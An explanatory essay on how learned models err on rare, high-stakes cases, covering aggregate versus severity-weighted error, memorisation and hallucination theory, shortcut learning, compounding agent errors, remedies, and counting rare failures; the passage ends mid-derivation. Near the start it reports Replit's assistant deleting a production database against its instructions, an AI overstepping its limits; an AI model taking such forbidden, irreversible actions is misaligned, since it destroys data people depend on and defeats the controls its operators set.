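# Automating rare, high-stakes tasks with learned models: error rates on infrequent cases and the trade-off against speed

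## What makes a task rare and high-stakes

Learned models are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. They now edit software, steer cars and read mammograms. People usually judge them by accuracy, the share of cases they get right, which works well enough when every mistake does about the same harm.

A task is rare and high-stakes when it makes up a small part of the work and a mistake in it does far more harm than a mistake elsewhere. For example, most changes made by a coding agent (a language model with tools for changing files and running commands) are easy to undo, but a few are not. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database, the live store of records on which a company's customers depend, although its instructions forbade it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)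 cites this incident in arguing against judging agents by their average success.

### The terms, and an invented firm

An action class is a group of similar actions or cases that are counted together, such as changes to a production database. Its base rate is the share of all actions or cases that belong to it. Its conditional error rate is the share of its cases that the model gets wrong. The aggregate error rate is the share of cases in all classes combined that the model gets wrong. Severity is the harm caused by one error, measured in money or another stated unit.

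A hypothetical firm's coding agent performs 10,000 actions a month. Nearly all are ordinary code edits, and 20 are changes to the production database. The figures below are also made up, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Action class | Actions a month | Base rate | Conditional error rate | Expected errors a month | Severity | Expected cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | 9,980 | 99.8% | 0.5% | 49.9 | $100 | $4,990 |
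| Production database changes | 20 | 0.2% | 5% | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| All actions | 10,000 | 100% | 0.51% | 50.9 | | $54,990 |

The severities in the table are averages. A bad database change might do no damage because a backup is available, or it might do ten times the damage listed.

A base rate of 0.2% is plausible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from the company's public interface for developers and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. That category is wider than severe actions, since it includes sending an email to a customer, which seldom does $50,000 of damage. The estimate is also uncertain, because Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Because the study sampled single calls, deployments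 that make long runs of calls, such as software work with repeated file edits, weigh more heavily than they would in a count of deployments.

### How the aggregate error rate adds up

The number of errors in a class is the number of actions times the class's base rate times its conditional error rate. Add these up over the classes, divide by the number of actions, and the result is

aggregate error rate = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₖeₖ

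where b₁ is the base rate of class 1, e₁ is its conditional error rate, and so on through all k classes. The base rates sum to 1. For the firm this comes to 0.998 × 0.005 + 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.00509, or 0.51%.

Database changes have a weight of 0.002 in this sum, so their error rate barely affects it. If the agent got every database change wrong, the aggregate error rate would rise only from 0.51% to 0.70%, and the firm could still truthfully advertise an agent that is right more than 99% of the time. An aggregate rate of 0.51% means about 51 errors a month, and there are only 20 database changes, so the error rate on database changes could be anywhere from zero to 100% judging from the aggregate alone.

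This is an old criticism of accuracy as a measure. *Mining with Rarity* (Weiss, 2004), a survey of how rare data affect learning programs, notes that when two classes split 90 to 10, the common class counts nine times as much toward accuracy as the rare one. In the invented firm, ordinary edits count 499 times as much as database changes.

### What severity adds

The expected cost of errors is the probability of an error times its severity, summed over the cases. Database changes are 0.2% of the agent's actions and about 2% of its errors, but they account for about 91% of the expected cost, as the table's last column shows. An ordinary edit has an expected cost of 50 cents (0.5% of $100). A database change has an expected cost of $2,500 (5% of $50,000), which is 5,000 times as much, and the agent makes only 499 edits for every database change.

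Trying to lower the aggregate error rate can therefore direct effort at the wrong errors. Halving the error rate on ordinary edits would cut the aggregate rate almost in half, to 0.26%, and save the firm about $2,500 a month. Halving the error rate on database changes would save $25,000 a month, even though the aggregate rate would stay at 0.50%.

A model can have a lower aggregate error rate and still produce a worse outcome. Suppose a vendor offers the firm a newer model that gets 0.3% of ordinary edits and 15% of database changes wrong. The aggregate error rate drops to 0.33%, but the expected cost of errors rises to about $153,000 a month.

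Ranking real systems by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by risk. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested systems that hear a request and choose an action, where the speaker's voice should sometimes change the choice. It ranked 32 machine respondents by strict accuracy and by severity-weighted risk per 100 calls. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.48. Risk alone was no better a guide to quality. One model, Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, ranked among the three safest respondents with a strict accuracy of 9%, and it asked for clarification on 73% of the cases that called for a protective action. A system that rarely acts makes few severe mistakes, so evaluations need to report risk alongside a measure of the work done.

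The severities are judgments, and in the same test, other reasonable weights changed the order in the middle of the ranking. Rabanser and colleagues, following Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 work on risk, compute risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the expected severity of the breach. They grade severity as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst error counts four times as much as the mildest. If the invented firm graded its ordinary errors low and its database errors high, database changes would make up about 7% of the weighted harm, compared with 91% of the harm in dollars. A short scale of grades cannot represent costs that differ by a factor of 500, which is a good reason to state severity in money, hours of lost service or lives wherever anyone can estimate them.

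Rabanser and colleagues partly guard against this problem by leaving safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. Similarly, the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which they cite, applies only to catastrophes, so no number of smooth landings can offset a breach.

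### Why time saved grows with frequency and severity does not

The total time an agent saves on a type of task depends on how often it does that task. If it saves the same number of minutes on every action, the 9,980 ordinary edits account for 99.8% of the time saved and the 20 database changes account for 0.2%. The harm from a single error doesn't depend on how often the task is done. Wiping the customer records harms the firm just as much whether it changes its database twice a month or 2,000 times.

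Total expected harm grows as a task becomes more common, because more database changes mean more errors. The time saved grows in the same proportion, so the trade-off for each action doesn't depend on frequency. However many database changes there are, each one saves minutes and has an expected cost of $2,500.

Frequency matters because some of the work needed to automate a task is about the same however often the task occurs. Writing tests for database changes, restricting the agent's permissions and setting up a review take about as much work for 20 changes a month as for 20,000, but automating 20 changes may save too little time to justify that work. Harm from rare tasks is also irregular. At a 5% error rate, if errors are independent, about 36% of months with 20 changes would have no bad ones (0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times). At a 0.5% error rate, about 90% of months would have none.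 The firm saves time every month but suffers losses only occasionally, so a manager who decides whether to automate after one good quarter has seen most of the benefit and perhaps none of the harm.

### Rare cases and rare failures

People use "rare" to describe both cases and failures in this area. A rare case is one the model seldom meets, while a rare failure is an error on a kind of case that the model meets often and seldom gets wrong. The firm's database changes are rare cases, but the model fails on them fairly often, at a rate of one in 20, compared with one in 200 for the firm's ordinary edits, which are common cases.

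Weiss's examples of rare cases include oil slicks, which appear in only 41 of a set of 937 satellite images, and a rare form of cancer within a set of blood tests. He distinguishes relative from absolute rarity. A class that makes up 1% of a data set is relatively rare whatever the size of the set, but it has ten examples in a set of a thousand and 100,000 in a set of ten million. He finds that both kinds of rarity cause trouble for learning programs. He also notes that a case is rare only relative to some distribution. Database changes make up 0.2% of the firm's own workload, but their share of the model's training data may be quite different, and the firm probably does not know that share.

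The obvious remedy for a rare case is more examples of it. *TabAgent* (2026) replaces a component of a language-model agent with a cheap classifier trained on the agent's logs. Delete and create actions appear less often in those logs than read and update actions, so the classifier has fewer examples of them to learn from. Genuine omissions made up 7% of the errors that the researchers sampled, and some of them involved these infrequent operations. Rewording the existing examples helped only to a degree, because it added no new kinds of situation. The paper recommends a larger training set or oversampling the infrequent operations. To measure the error rate on a rare class, someone also has to gather or stage enough cases of it, for instance by running the agent against a copy of the database, and report that rate separately.

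When a model fails only rarely on a common kind of case, more examples of that kind help much less, because the model has already seen plenty and handles nearly all of them correctly. It usually helps more to add something that catches the error or limits its harm, such as an automatic check or a backup. Test cases are easy to get, but it may take an enormous number of them to see one failure.

Whether a failure counts as a rare failure or a rare case can depend on how actions are grouped. Editing a settings file is an ordinary action, but it can do damage when there is a hazard, meaning a feature of the situation that makes an ordinary action harmful, such as a test database that the live site also uses. If all edits are counted together, the damage looks like a rare failure with no pattern. Once someone notices the shared database, edits made under that condition can be treated as a rare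 case with a high conditional error rate, using the remedies that suit rare cases. Weiss warned that common classes can contain rare cases, and that these are not easy to identify outside artificial examples.

### Human error rates in driving and flying

People usually perform a high-stakes task before a model takes it over, and drivers and pilots cause very few deaths per decision. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a LessWrong post, estimates the rates. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, about one decision in 10 billion ends in a death. Commercial aviation had about 40 million flights a year before the pandemic and a handful of fatal crashes. If each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to crash, about one chance in a billion ends in a fatal crash. The post calls these "rough Fermi estimates"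 (order-of-magnitude calculations from round numbers), and the 100 in each is an assumption.

Newer counts give about the same orders of magnitude. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety agency, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. On the same assumption, that is one death in about 9 billion decisions. The airline association IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Over 2021–2025, it counted one per 5.6 million flights, or about one in 560 million chances.

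These figures count only fatal outcomes, while the error rate of an agent that gets one database change in 20 wrong counts every mistake, which is partly why the agent looks hopeless by comparison. One commenter on the post, ArthurB, objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile. ArthurB argued that they make many more decisions than that and can correct most of the wrong ones later.

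Evidence from cockpits supports him. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports observations from more than 4,500 regular airline flights. About 80% of the flights had at least one crew error, and the average was about three per flight. Crews mismanaged roughly a quarter of these errors, meaning that the error led to another or put the aircraft in a state with reduced safety margins. At three errors a flight and one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, crews would make some 17 million errors for every fatal accident. That figure is as rough as the post's own, because the two counts come from different decades and crews do not cause every accident. Still, pilots clearly make errors often, and it is extremely rare for one to go unstopped and end in a fatal accident.

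Much of what prevents failures in these tasks lies outside the person. Other commenters credited institutional safeguards and a century of work by road and vehicle engineers. Another, Bucky, suspected a selection effect in which tasks that people couldn't do reliably would not exist or would take a more forgiving form. This seems right. A model can benefit from the same guard rails and backups as a person, but those protections developed in response to human mistakes and may not catch a model's mistakes if they are different.

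The comparison also depends on which human is the baseline. ArthurB wanted the bar to be a rested and attentive driver, since the average includes drunk and tired ones. Douglas_Knight replied that if robots replaced all drivers, the average driver would be the right comparison. By that standard, the invented firm would compare the agent with the engineers who would otherwise make the database changes, with the same backups and sign-offs for both. The firm can't infer its engineers' error rate from the figures of one in 10 billion for roads or one in a billion for aviation.

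## Why learned models do worse on infrequent cases

The hypothetical firm's agent gets 5% of database changes wrong, compared with 0.5% of ordinary edits. These figures are invented, but learned models often do have higher error rates on infrequent cases. This gap has several causes, which can operate at the same time. They all depend on how often a kind of case appears in the training data, which may differ from how often the firm encounters it.

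### Training loss counts a class by its frequency

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to lower a quantity called the loss, which is larger when the model's outputs are worse. The usual loss is an average over the training examples. If b₁ is the share of examples that belong to class 1 and L₁ is the average loss on them, then

training loss = b₁L₁ + b₂L₂ + … + bₖLₖ

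Like the aggregate error rate, this sum weights each kind of action by its frequency and ignores the severity of errors. Suppose the training data had the firm's mix of actions, and an adjustment lowered the loss on ordinary edits by 0.001 but raised it on database changes by 0.4. The total would fall by about 0.0002 (0.998 × 0.001 minus 0.002 × 0.4), so training would move toward the adjustment even though it makes the model far worse at database changes.

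The weighting does harm only when the classes compete, as they do in a model too small to fit both. Large networks can often fit all the classes. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that deep-learning systems typically fit 95–100% of their training examples, even on tasks where they get only 50–80% of new cases right. Once a model fits every training example, each class's loss is close to zero and the weights hardly matter. Its errors on rare cases then come from failing to generalize to new cases, which is harder for a class with few examples.

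### Cases seen once or never

If a kind of case makes up a fraction f of the data, and a training set holds n examples chosen independently, the chance that the set contains none of that kind is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1 in 100,000 and n = 100,000, that chance is 37%. The chance of exactly one example is also 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

Rare kinds of cases can matter together even if each hardly matters alone, because there may be thousands of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, so that together they make up 10% of the data. A training set of 100,000 examples would miss about 3,700 of these kinds, which would account for 3.7% of later cases. About 3,700 other kinds would appear exactly once, making up 3.7% of the training set. These two shares tend to be close in general, which is the basis of an estimator devised by Alan Turing and published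 by I. J. Good in 1953. It uses the share of a sample made up of kinds that appear only once to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next case will be of a kind not in the sample. The estimate requires no data beyond the sample itself.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, as photographs of birds are a mixture of species, angles and backgrounds. He supposes that a program may do badly on a subpopulation until it has been trained on at least one example from it, and asks whether the program should learn a one-off, the only training example from its subpopulation. If that subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, learning the one-off improves accuracy on about one in every n future cases. If the subpopulation is much rarer, learning the one-off has almost no benefit. One example isn't enough to distinguish these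 possibilities, so a program has to learn all its one-offs to benefit from the useful ones.

When the rest of the data gives no clue to the right answer, learning a one-off means memorising it. Feldman measures memorisation as the probability that the model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability that it gets it right after training on everything else. His main theorem puts a price on failing to memorise:

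expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × expected number of one-offs the model gets wrong

Here τ is the average frequency of a kind of case, given that it appeared exactly once in n examples. The numerical illustration uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A program that fits these examples badly has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

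Some training methods protect privacy by limiting how much any one example can influence the model, which prevents it from memorising single labels. Feldman reports that such training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN (photographed house numbers). That fits his account, though privacy methods also disturb training in other ways. He also argues that compressing a model, which limits what it can memorise, reduces accuracy more on infrequent subgroups than on frequent ones. A firm that replaces its coding agent with a smaller, cheaper version should therefore retest the agent separately on database changes, even if the aggregate error rate hardly changes.

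The model may also learn the wrong answer for a whole subpopulation if its only training example from that subpopulation is mislabeled, because there are no other examples to correct the error.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that such theoretical results may not hold for more typical data sets. Memorised examples can also be more useful than Feldman's account implies. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine what it has memorised about rare examples to handle combinations that weren't in its training data.

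### Facts that appear once in a language model's training data

Language models answer many questions that no rule can answer, so one-offs matter a great deal for them. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower bound on how often a model hallucinates such facts, which means producing plausible but false ones. The bound covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, but not systematic facts, such as that 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can get these from a rule. The proof assumes that each training document contains at most one fact and no false ones, and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

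A model is calibrated if the statements it gives a certain probability make up about that share of natural text. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they will have in future text. This probability is the missing mass, which is roughly the share of facts seen once. But the model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so when it generates an unseen statement, that statement is nearly always false. If half of all posts about lunch appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should generate false descriptions of lunch about half the time.

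In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the argument extends to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It starts from the easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half the statements are valid and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting if one accepts a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

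rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration. If a birthday is missing from the training data, nothing there distinguishes the correct date from the 364 wrong ones, so the model can't reliably sort valid statements about it from invalid ones and therefore can't reliably generate a valid one. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

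The exact theorem is a little weaker than this summary because it subtracts three terms from the 20%: miscalibration, two divided by the number of wrong answers (about half a percentage point for birthdays), and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the last term is also about half a point, so a calibrated model's error rate must be at least about 19%. With a million examples, it is nearly 12 points, and the minimum drops to about 8%. The bound is therefore useful mainly for very large training sets, such as those used for language models. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the share of one-offs, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

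All this applies to a base model, which comes out of the first stage of training, where it learns to predict text. A system could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" to everything outside a fixed list of questions, but it would then be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used the same trade-off to reduce hallucination by deliberately making models less calibrated, so that the models put more probability on facts they had learned well.

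Giving up calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under the same assumption about unseen statements, a model hallucinates because it gives probability to statements absent from its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. They also prove that more data alone can't eliminate these errors while the model still generates unseen statements. One version of the earlier bound had left this open, because it grew weaker as the training set grew.

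These theorems assume that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, and this assumption is their main weakness when applied to skilled work. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, instead assume that the data make some unseen statements more plausible than others, and that discoveries come from this plausible group. They trained models from two open-weight families (models whose parameters anyone can download) to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The right answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with a larger share of one-off facts consistently produced more correct discoveries. A model can therefore sometimes get an unseen case right, but in their account a model that makes discoveries also makes errors at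 a proportional rate. If every plausible candidate has an even chance of being true, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery.

Changing a production database involves both systematic and arbitrary facts. The rules of the database's command language are systematic, and examples of them are plentiful. This firm's test database also serves the live site, which is an arbitrary fact about one company that probably appears nowhere in the training data. More general training would make the agent better at writing commands, but the agent would still have to look up or ask whether the database is shared.

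### The curse of rarity

Rare cases can be hard to learn from even when the data contain them. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, attribute this to the way neural networks learn. Each training step computes the direction in which the parameters should move (the gradient) for each example in a batch, then moves them along the average. If only dangerous situations carry information about how to avoid a crash, and nearly all the examples are uneventful driving, then most of the gradients in the average are noise.

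Their theorem compares two ways of estimating the gradient from the same batch. The first averages the gradients of all the examples, and the second does the same after setting the gradients of ordinary examples to zero. If ordinary gradients cancel out on average, both estimates are correct on average, but the first is noisier because ordinary gradients cancel only approximately in any one batch. If the squared size of a gradient also doesn't depend on whether the example is ordinary or rare, the first estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the second, where ρ is the share of rare examples. That factor is 500 in the firm's mix, where ρ is 0.002, and a million for events that make up one in a million examples.

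Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity, but they define rarity on a logarithmic scale, as the number of powers of ten by which an event falls short of certainty, so the exponential is 1/ρ. Liu and Feng (2022), a preprint with the same title, states it in this form. The growth is less steep than "exponential" may suggest, but the effect is still large. A batch of 1,000 examples from the firm's mix would have two database changes on average, and about one batch in seven would have none. If the events were as rare as one in a million, 999 batches in 1,000 would have none.

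The theorem's conditions limit what it explains. Liu and Feng expect the assumption about the size of gradients to hold mainly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. A model that has learned ordinary cases well gets only small gradients from them, so the noise should shrink as training goes on. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that ordinary examples contribute nothing. This suits Liu and Feng's task of training simulated vehicles to provoke crashes in a test, but it suits a coding agent less well because ordinary edits teach much of what a database change requires. Liu and Feng reply that the conditions simplify the mathematics and needn't hold exactly.

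Their practical observations don't depend on the theorem. In safety-critical perception, common examples often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while the standard methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. As a self-driving car improves, it also meets fewer dangerous situations to learn from.

### Shortcuts learned on common cases

A model can also fail on a rare subgroup because of something it learned from the common ones. Training reinforces any feature that predicts the answer in most examples, even if it has nothing to do with why the answer is right.

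*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2020) reports an example from chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain, and most images of collapsed lungs in a widely used data set show one. A model trained on this data set scored 0.94 on patients with a drain but 0.77 on patients without one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of sick above healthy patients and 0.5 is guesswork. Doctors may not yet have noticed the condition in patients without a drain, so the model did worst where a diagnosis would help most. The paper uses the term "hidden stratification" for cases where a labelled class contains important unlabelled subgroups.

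Detectors for self-driving cars also do worse on unusual vehicles, although a lack of examples may matter more there than a shortcut. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, studied a detector that finds vehicles in data from Waymo's self-driving cars. About 96% of the vehicles are regular-sized, between three and seven metres in their longest dimension. Trained on the full set of human labels, the detector had an average precision of 0.900 on regular vehicles and 0.602 on large ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real objects without raising false alarms.

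Replacing 90% of a detector's human training labels with labels from a separate program raised its overall score slightly, from 0.895 to 0.902, but lowered its score on large vehicles from 0.602 to 0.419. An engineer who checked only the overall score would have approved the cheaper method without noticing that it made the car much worse at detecting large vehicles.

A coding agent could learn to rely on a database's name when deciding whether to wipe it. If databases with "test" in their names are nearly always safe to wipe, the name predicts the right action in nearly every training example, so training does little to teach the agent to check what else is connected to the database. The agent would then wipe the rare test database that is unsafe to wipe, and these errors would barely change the error rate in an evaluation that counts all wipes of test databases together.

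### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

The causes so far concern single decisions, but agents and self-driving cars make many in sequence, and each decision affects what the model sees next. A model trained by imitation learns from records of an expert at work. The expert seldom gets into trouble, so the records contain few examples of how to get out of it. When the model makes a mistake the expert wouldn't have made, it may end up in a situation missing from its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

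Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound when a model imitates an expert. Suppose the model errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have met. In the worst case, one error takes it off the expert's path for good, and it gets every later step wrong. The expected number of errors over T steps can then grow with εT², compared with εT for a model that recovers at once.

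With an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model that always recovers from its errors makes an average of 0.02 errors in a 20-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. A model that never recovers averages about 0.2 errors in the 20-step task and about 19 in the 200-step task, so making the task ten times as long multiplies that model's errors by about 90.

This is a worst case, and coding agents often do better because failed tests and error messages give them a chance to correct their mistakes. Training can also include the model's own mistakes. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the model act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and adding the answers to the training data. Under suitable conditions, errors then grow in proportion to the length of the task. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own actions, has a similar advantage.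 None of this helps once the agent has deleted records that have no backup, so an agent needs to learn to be cautious just before actions it can't undo, as well as how to recover from other mistakes.

### Frequency effects in language models, then and now

Kandpal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of frequency on earlier language models by counting how many training documents were relevant to each of a set of trivia questions. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000.

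*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) found a related effect on tasks that have a rule. One task was to decode a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 also did better with a shift of 13 letters, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts that are no harder. The same group later tested o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, but it still did better on likely text than on unlikely text.

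Those models are old, and their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. One asks for the years in which Antonio de Padua María Severino López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president. The instructions told the models how answers would be scored. When a wrong answer lost three times as many points as a right answer gained, all four models scored below zero, so each gave more than one wrong answer for every three right ones. They would have scored higher by declining every question, which means they were overconfident.

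SimpleQA doesn't directly test the effect of frequency, because nobody counted how often each fact appeared in the four models' training data. The result still fits the theory, as does the paper's remark that language models seldom get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in training data. These four models date from 2025, and newer ones may know more of the answers. But no model can reliably answer a question about an unlisted birthday, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward models for declining to answer.

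### Remedies, and what they gain

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which multiplies each class's loss by a chosen weight. If the training data had the firm's mix of database changes and ordinary edits, a weight of 499 on database changes would make them count as much in training as all ordinary edits together. Weights can also reflect the severity of errors. With the invented costs, an error on a database change would count 500 times as much as one on an ordinary edit, and training would aim to minimize something close to the expected cost of errors.

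Reweighting 20 examples by a factor of 499 adds no information, and a mislabelled one now counts 499 times. Reweighting also does little for a network that already fits all its training examples, because a loss of zero multiplied by 499 is still zero.

Worst-group training has the same problem. It minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, instead of the average loss. Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this achieved little on its own in large networks, because a model that fits everything has no worst group in training. When they also kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points across three data sets, and average accuracy stayed high. This is compatible with Feldman's case for fitting everything, because his lower bound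 concerns the average error when nothing else in the data reveals the right answer. In these data sets the main problem was shortcuts, and a network can memorise the exceptions to a shortcut and still rely on the shortcut. The method requires labelled groups, so it can't help with a hazard that nobody has noticed.

#### Mining rare examples

Real examples add information but take a lot of effort to find. Jiang and colleagues first separated rare objects from hard ones. Rare objects are those the model lacks training data for, such as flatbed trailers. Hard objects are those the sensors barely capture, such as cars that are far away or mostly hidden. The model does poorly on both, but more examples help only with rare objects.

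Researchers trained a detector on 10% of the data with human labels, then ran it on the remaining 90%, whose labels they withheld, to find the objects most worth labelling. One method estimated how common each object was from the detector's internal description of it and chose the least common. Another trained five detectors and chose the objects on which they disagreed most. A variant of the second method first discarded hard objects (those more than 50 metres away or with few laser points on them). People labelled about 3% of the tracks found this way (a track is one object followed through a clip), and the researchers retrained the detector.

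| How the extra 3% was chosen | Large vehicles among the choices | Score, regular vehicles | Score, large vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra labels | – | 0.853 | 0.378 |
| At random | 2.6% | 0.881 | 0.355 |
| Detectors disagree | 13.7% | 0.879 | 0.353 |
| Detectors disagree, hard objects discarded | 24.6% | 0.893 | 0.478 |
| Least common | 30.6% | 0.888 | 0.483 |

Choosing objects by disagreement found five times as many large vehicles as choosing at random, but it didn't improve the detector's score on them. Discarding the hard objects raised that score by about 0.13. Even when the researchers used the true labels to pick objects on which the detector was wrong or had low confidence, the score on large vehicles was only 0.341. A team that collects its model's mistakes and trains on them may therefore spend most of its labelling budget on cases that more data would not fix.

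In their best version, Jiang and colleagues combined the two successful methods and used a stronger program to label the remaining objects. This version scored 0.571 on large vehicles, compared with 0.436 for a baseline with about as much human labelling. The difference of 0.135 is 31% of the baseline score, which is the paper's headline improvement. Labelling 6% of the tracks instead of 3% raised the score to 0.612, slightly above the 0.602 that the detector had reached with every human label. Labelling 9% brought no further gain.

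That is a large saving in labelling, but most of the original gap remains, since regular vehicles scored about 0.90 throughout. Mining brought the score for large vehicles back to where it was before labelling was reduced, but no higher. The remaining gap may be partly because large vehicles are harder to detect and partly because even the full data set has few of them. The paper lists the size of the data set as a limitation.

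The firm could sort its agent's failed database changes in the same way. If the agent mishandles an unusual type of migration, a few dozen more examples may help. A request to "clear out the old customers" is ambiguous if the engineer doesn't say which ones count as old, so the agent should ask.

#### Synthetic data and retrieval

When real examples are too scarce to mine, developers can generate them. Generated cases may repeat what the developers already know, as with *TabAgent*'s reworded examples. A simulator can produce new situations, but their accuracy depends on the simulator's. Liu and Feng warn that a small error in predicting how a pedestrian will move can turn a real danger into a false alarm or hide it.

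Liu and Feng argue in the preprint that a car should learn from near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show how to avoid a crash. A firm that stages failures on a copy of its database should likewise include runs in which the agent detected the shared database and stopped.

Retrieval lets the model look up a fact when it needs it instead of having to remember it from training. Kalai and Vempala point out that a database of facts can help even if it contains only training data, since a record that appears once is as easy to look up as one that appears a thousand times. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the model was given relevant documents, its accuracy depended much less on how often a fact had appeared in training. Retrieval is probably the best remedy for arbitrary facts about one company. A list of the firm's databases that notes which ones the live site uses takes little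 work to make and requires no retraining. The agent still has to consult the list before it acts, and the list has to be up to date.

### How far progress removes the problem

One reply is that the set of rare, unsolved tasks keeps shrinking. Much of the benefit of AI so far has come from tasks that models once handled badly and now handle reliably, and each generation of models does this for rarer tasks. Larger training sets support this reply because they are less likely to miss rare cases. A kind of case with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 100,000 examples, but only about a 0.005% chance of being absent from a million.

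Better reasoning can help even without more examples. Kalai and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, spells the word out and correctly counts one. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the difference came from the reasoning. Liu and Feng make a similar point about people, who typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours and so can't have learned to handle most dangerous situations by experiencing them.

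The reply is right about any particular task whose difficulty is systematic, but it is weaker about rare cases as a whole. Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed distributions, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the data set becomes. As the data set grows, some of these items appear again, but new items keep appearing for the first time. The firm's production database will also continue to hold facts that are in no public data set.

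How well a model does on a newly solved task also depends on whether it can tell that it has succeeded. An agent that writes a patch can run the tests and try again if they fail. It has no such check when the task is slightly unfamiliar and it doesn't know what a good result looks like. For example, if an agent wipes a shared test database, the command finishes without an error whether or not the database was safe to wipe.

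## Measuring an error rate by counting failures

To find out how often its agent gets database changes wrong, the firm has to run the agent on such changes and count the mistakes. This works well for common errors, but measuring rare ones takes far more trials than most people expect, and a test that finds no errors is easy to misread.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the solution of

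(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

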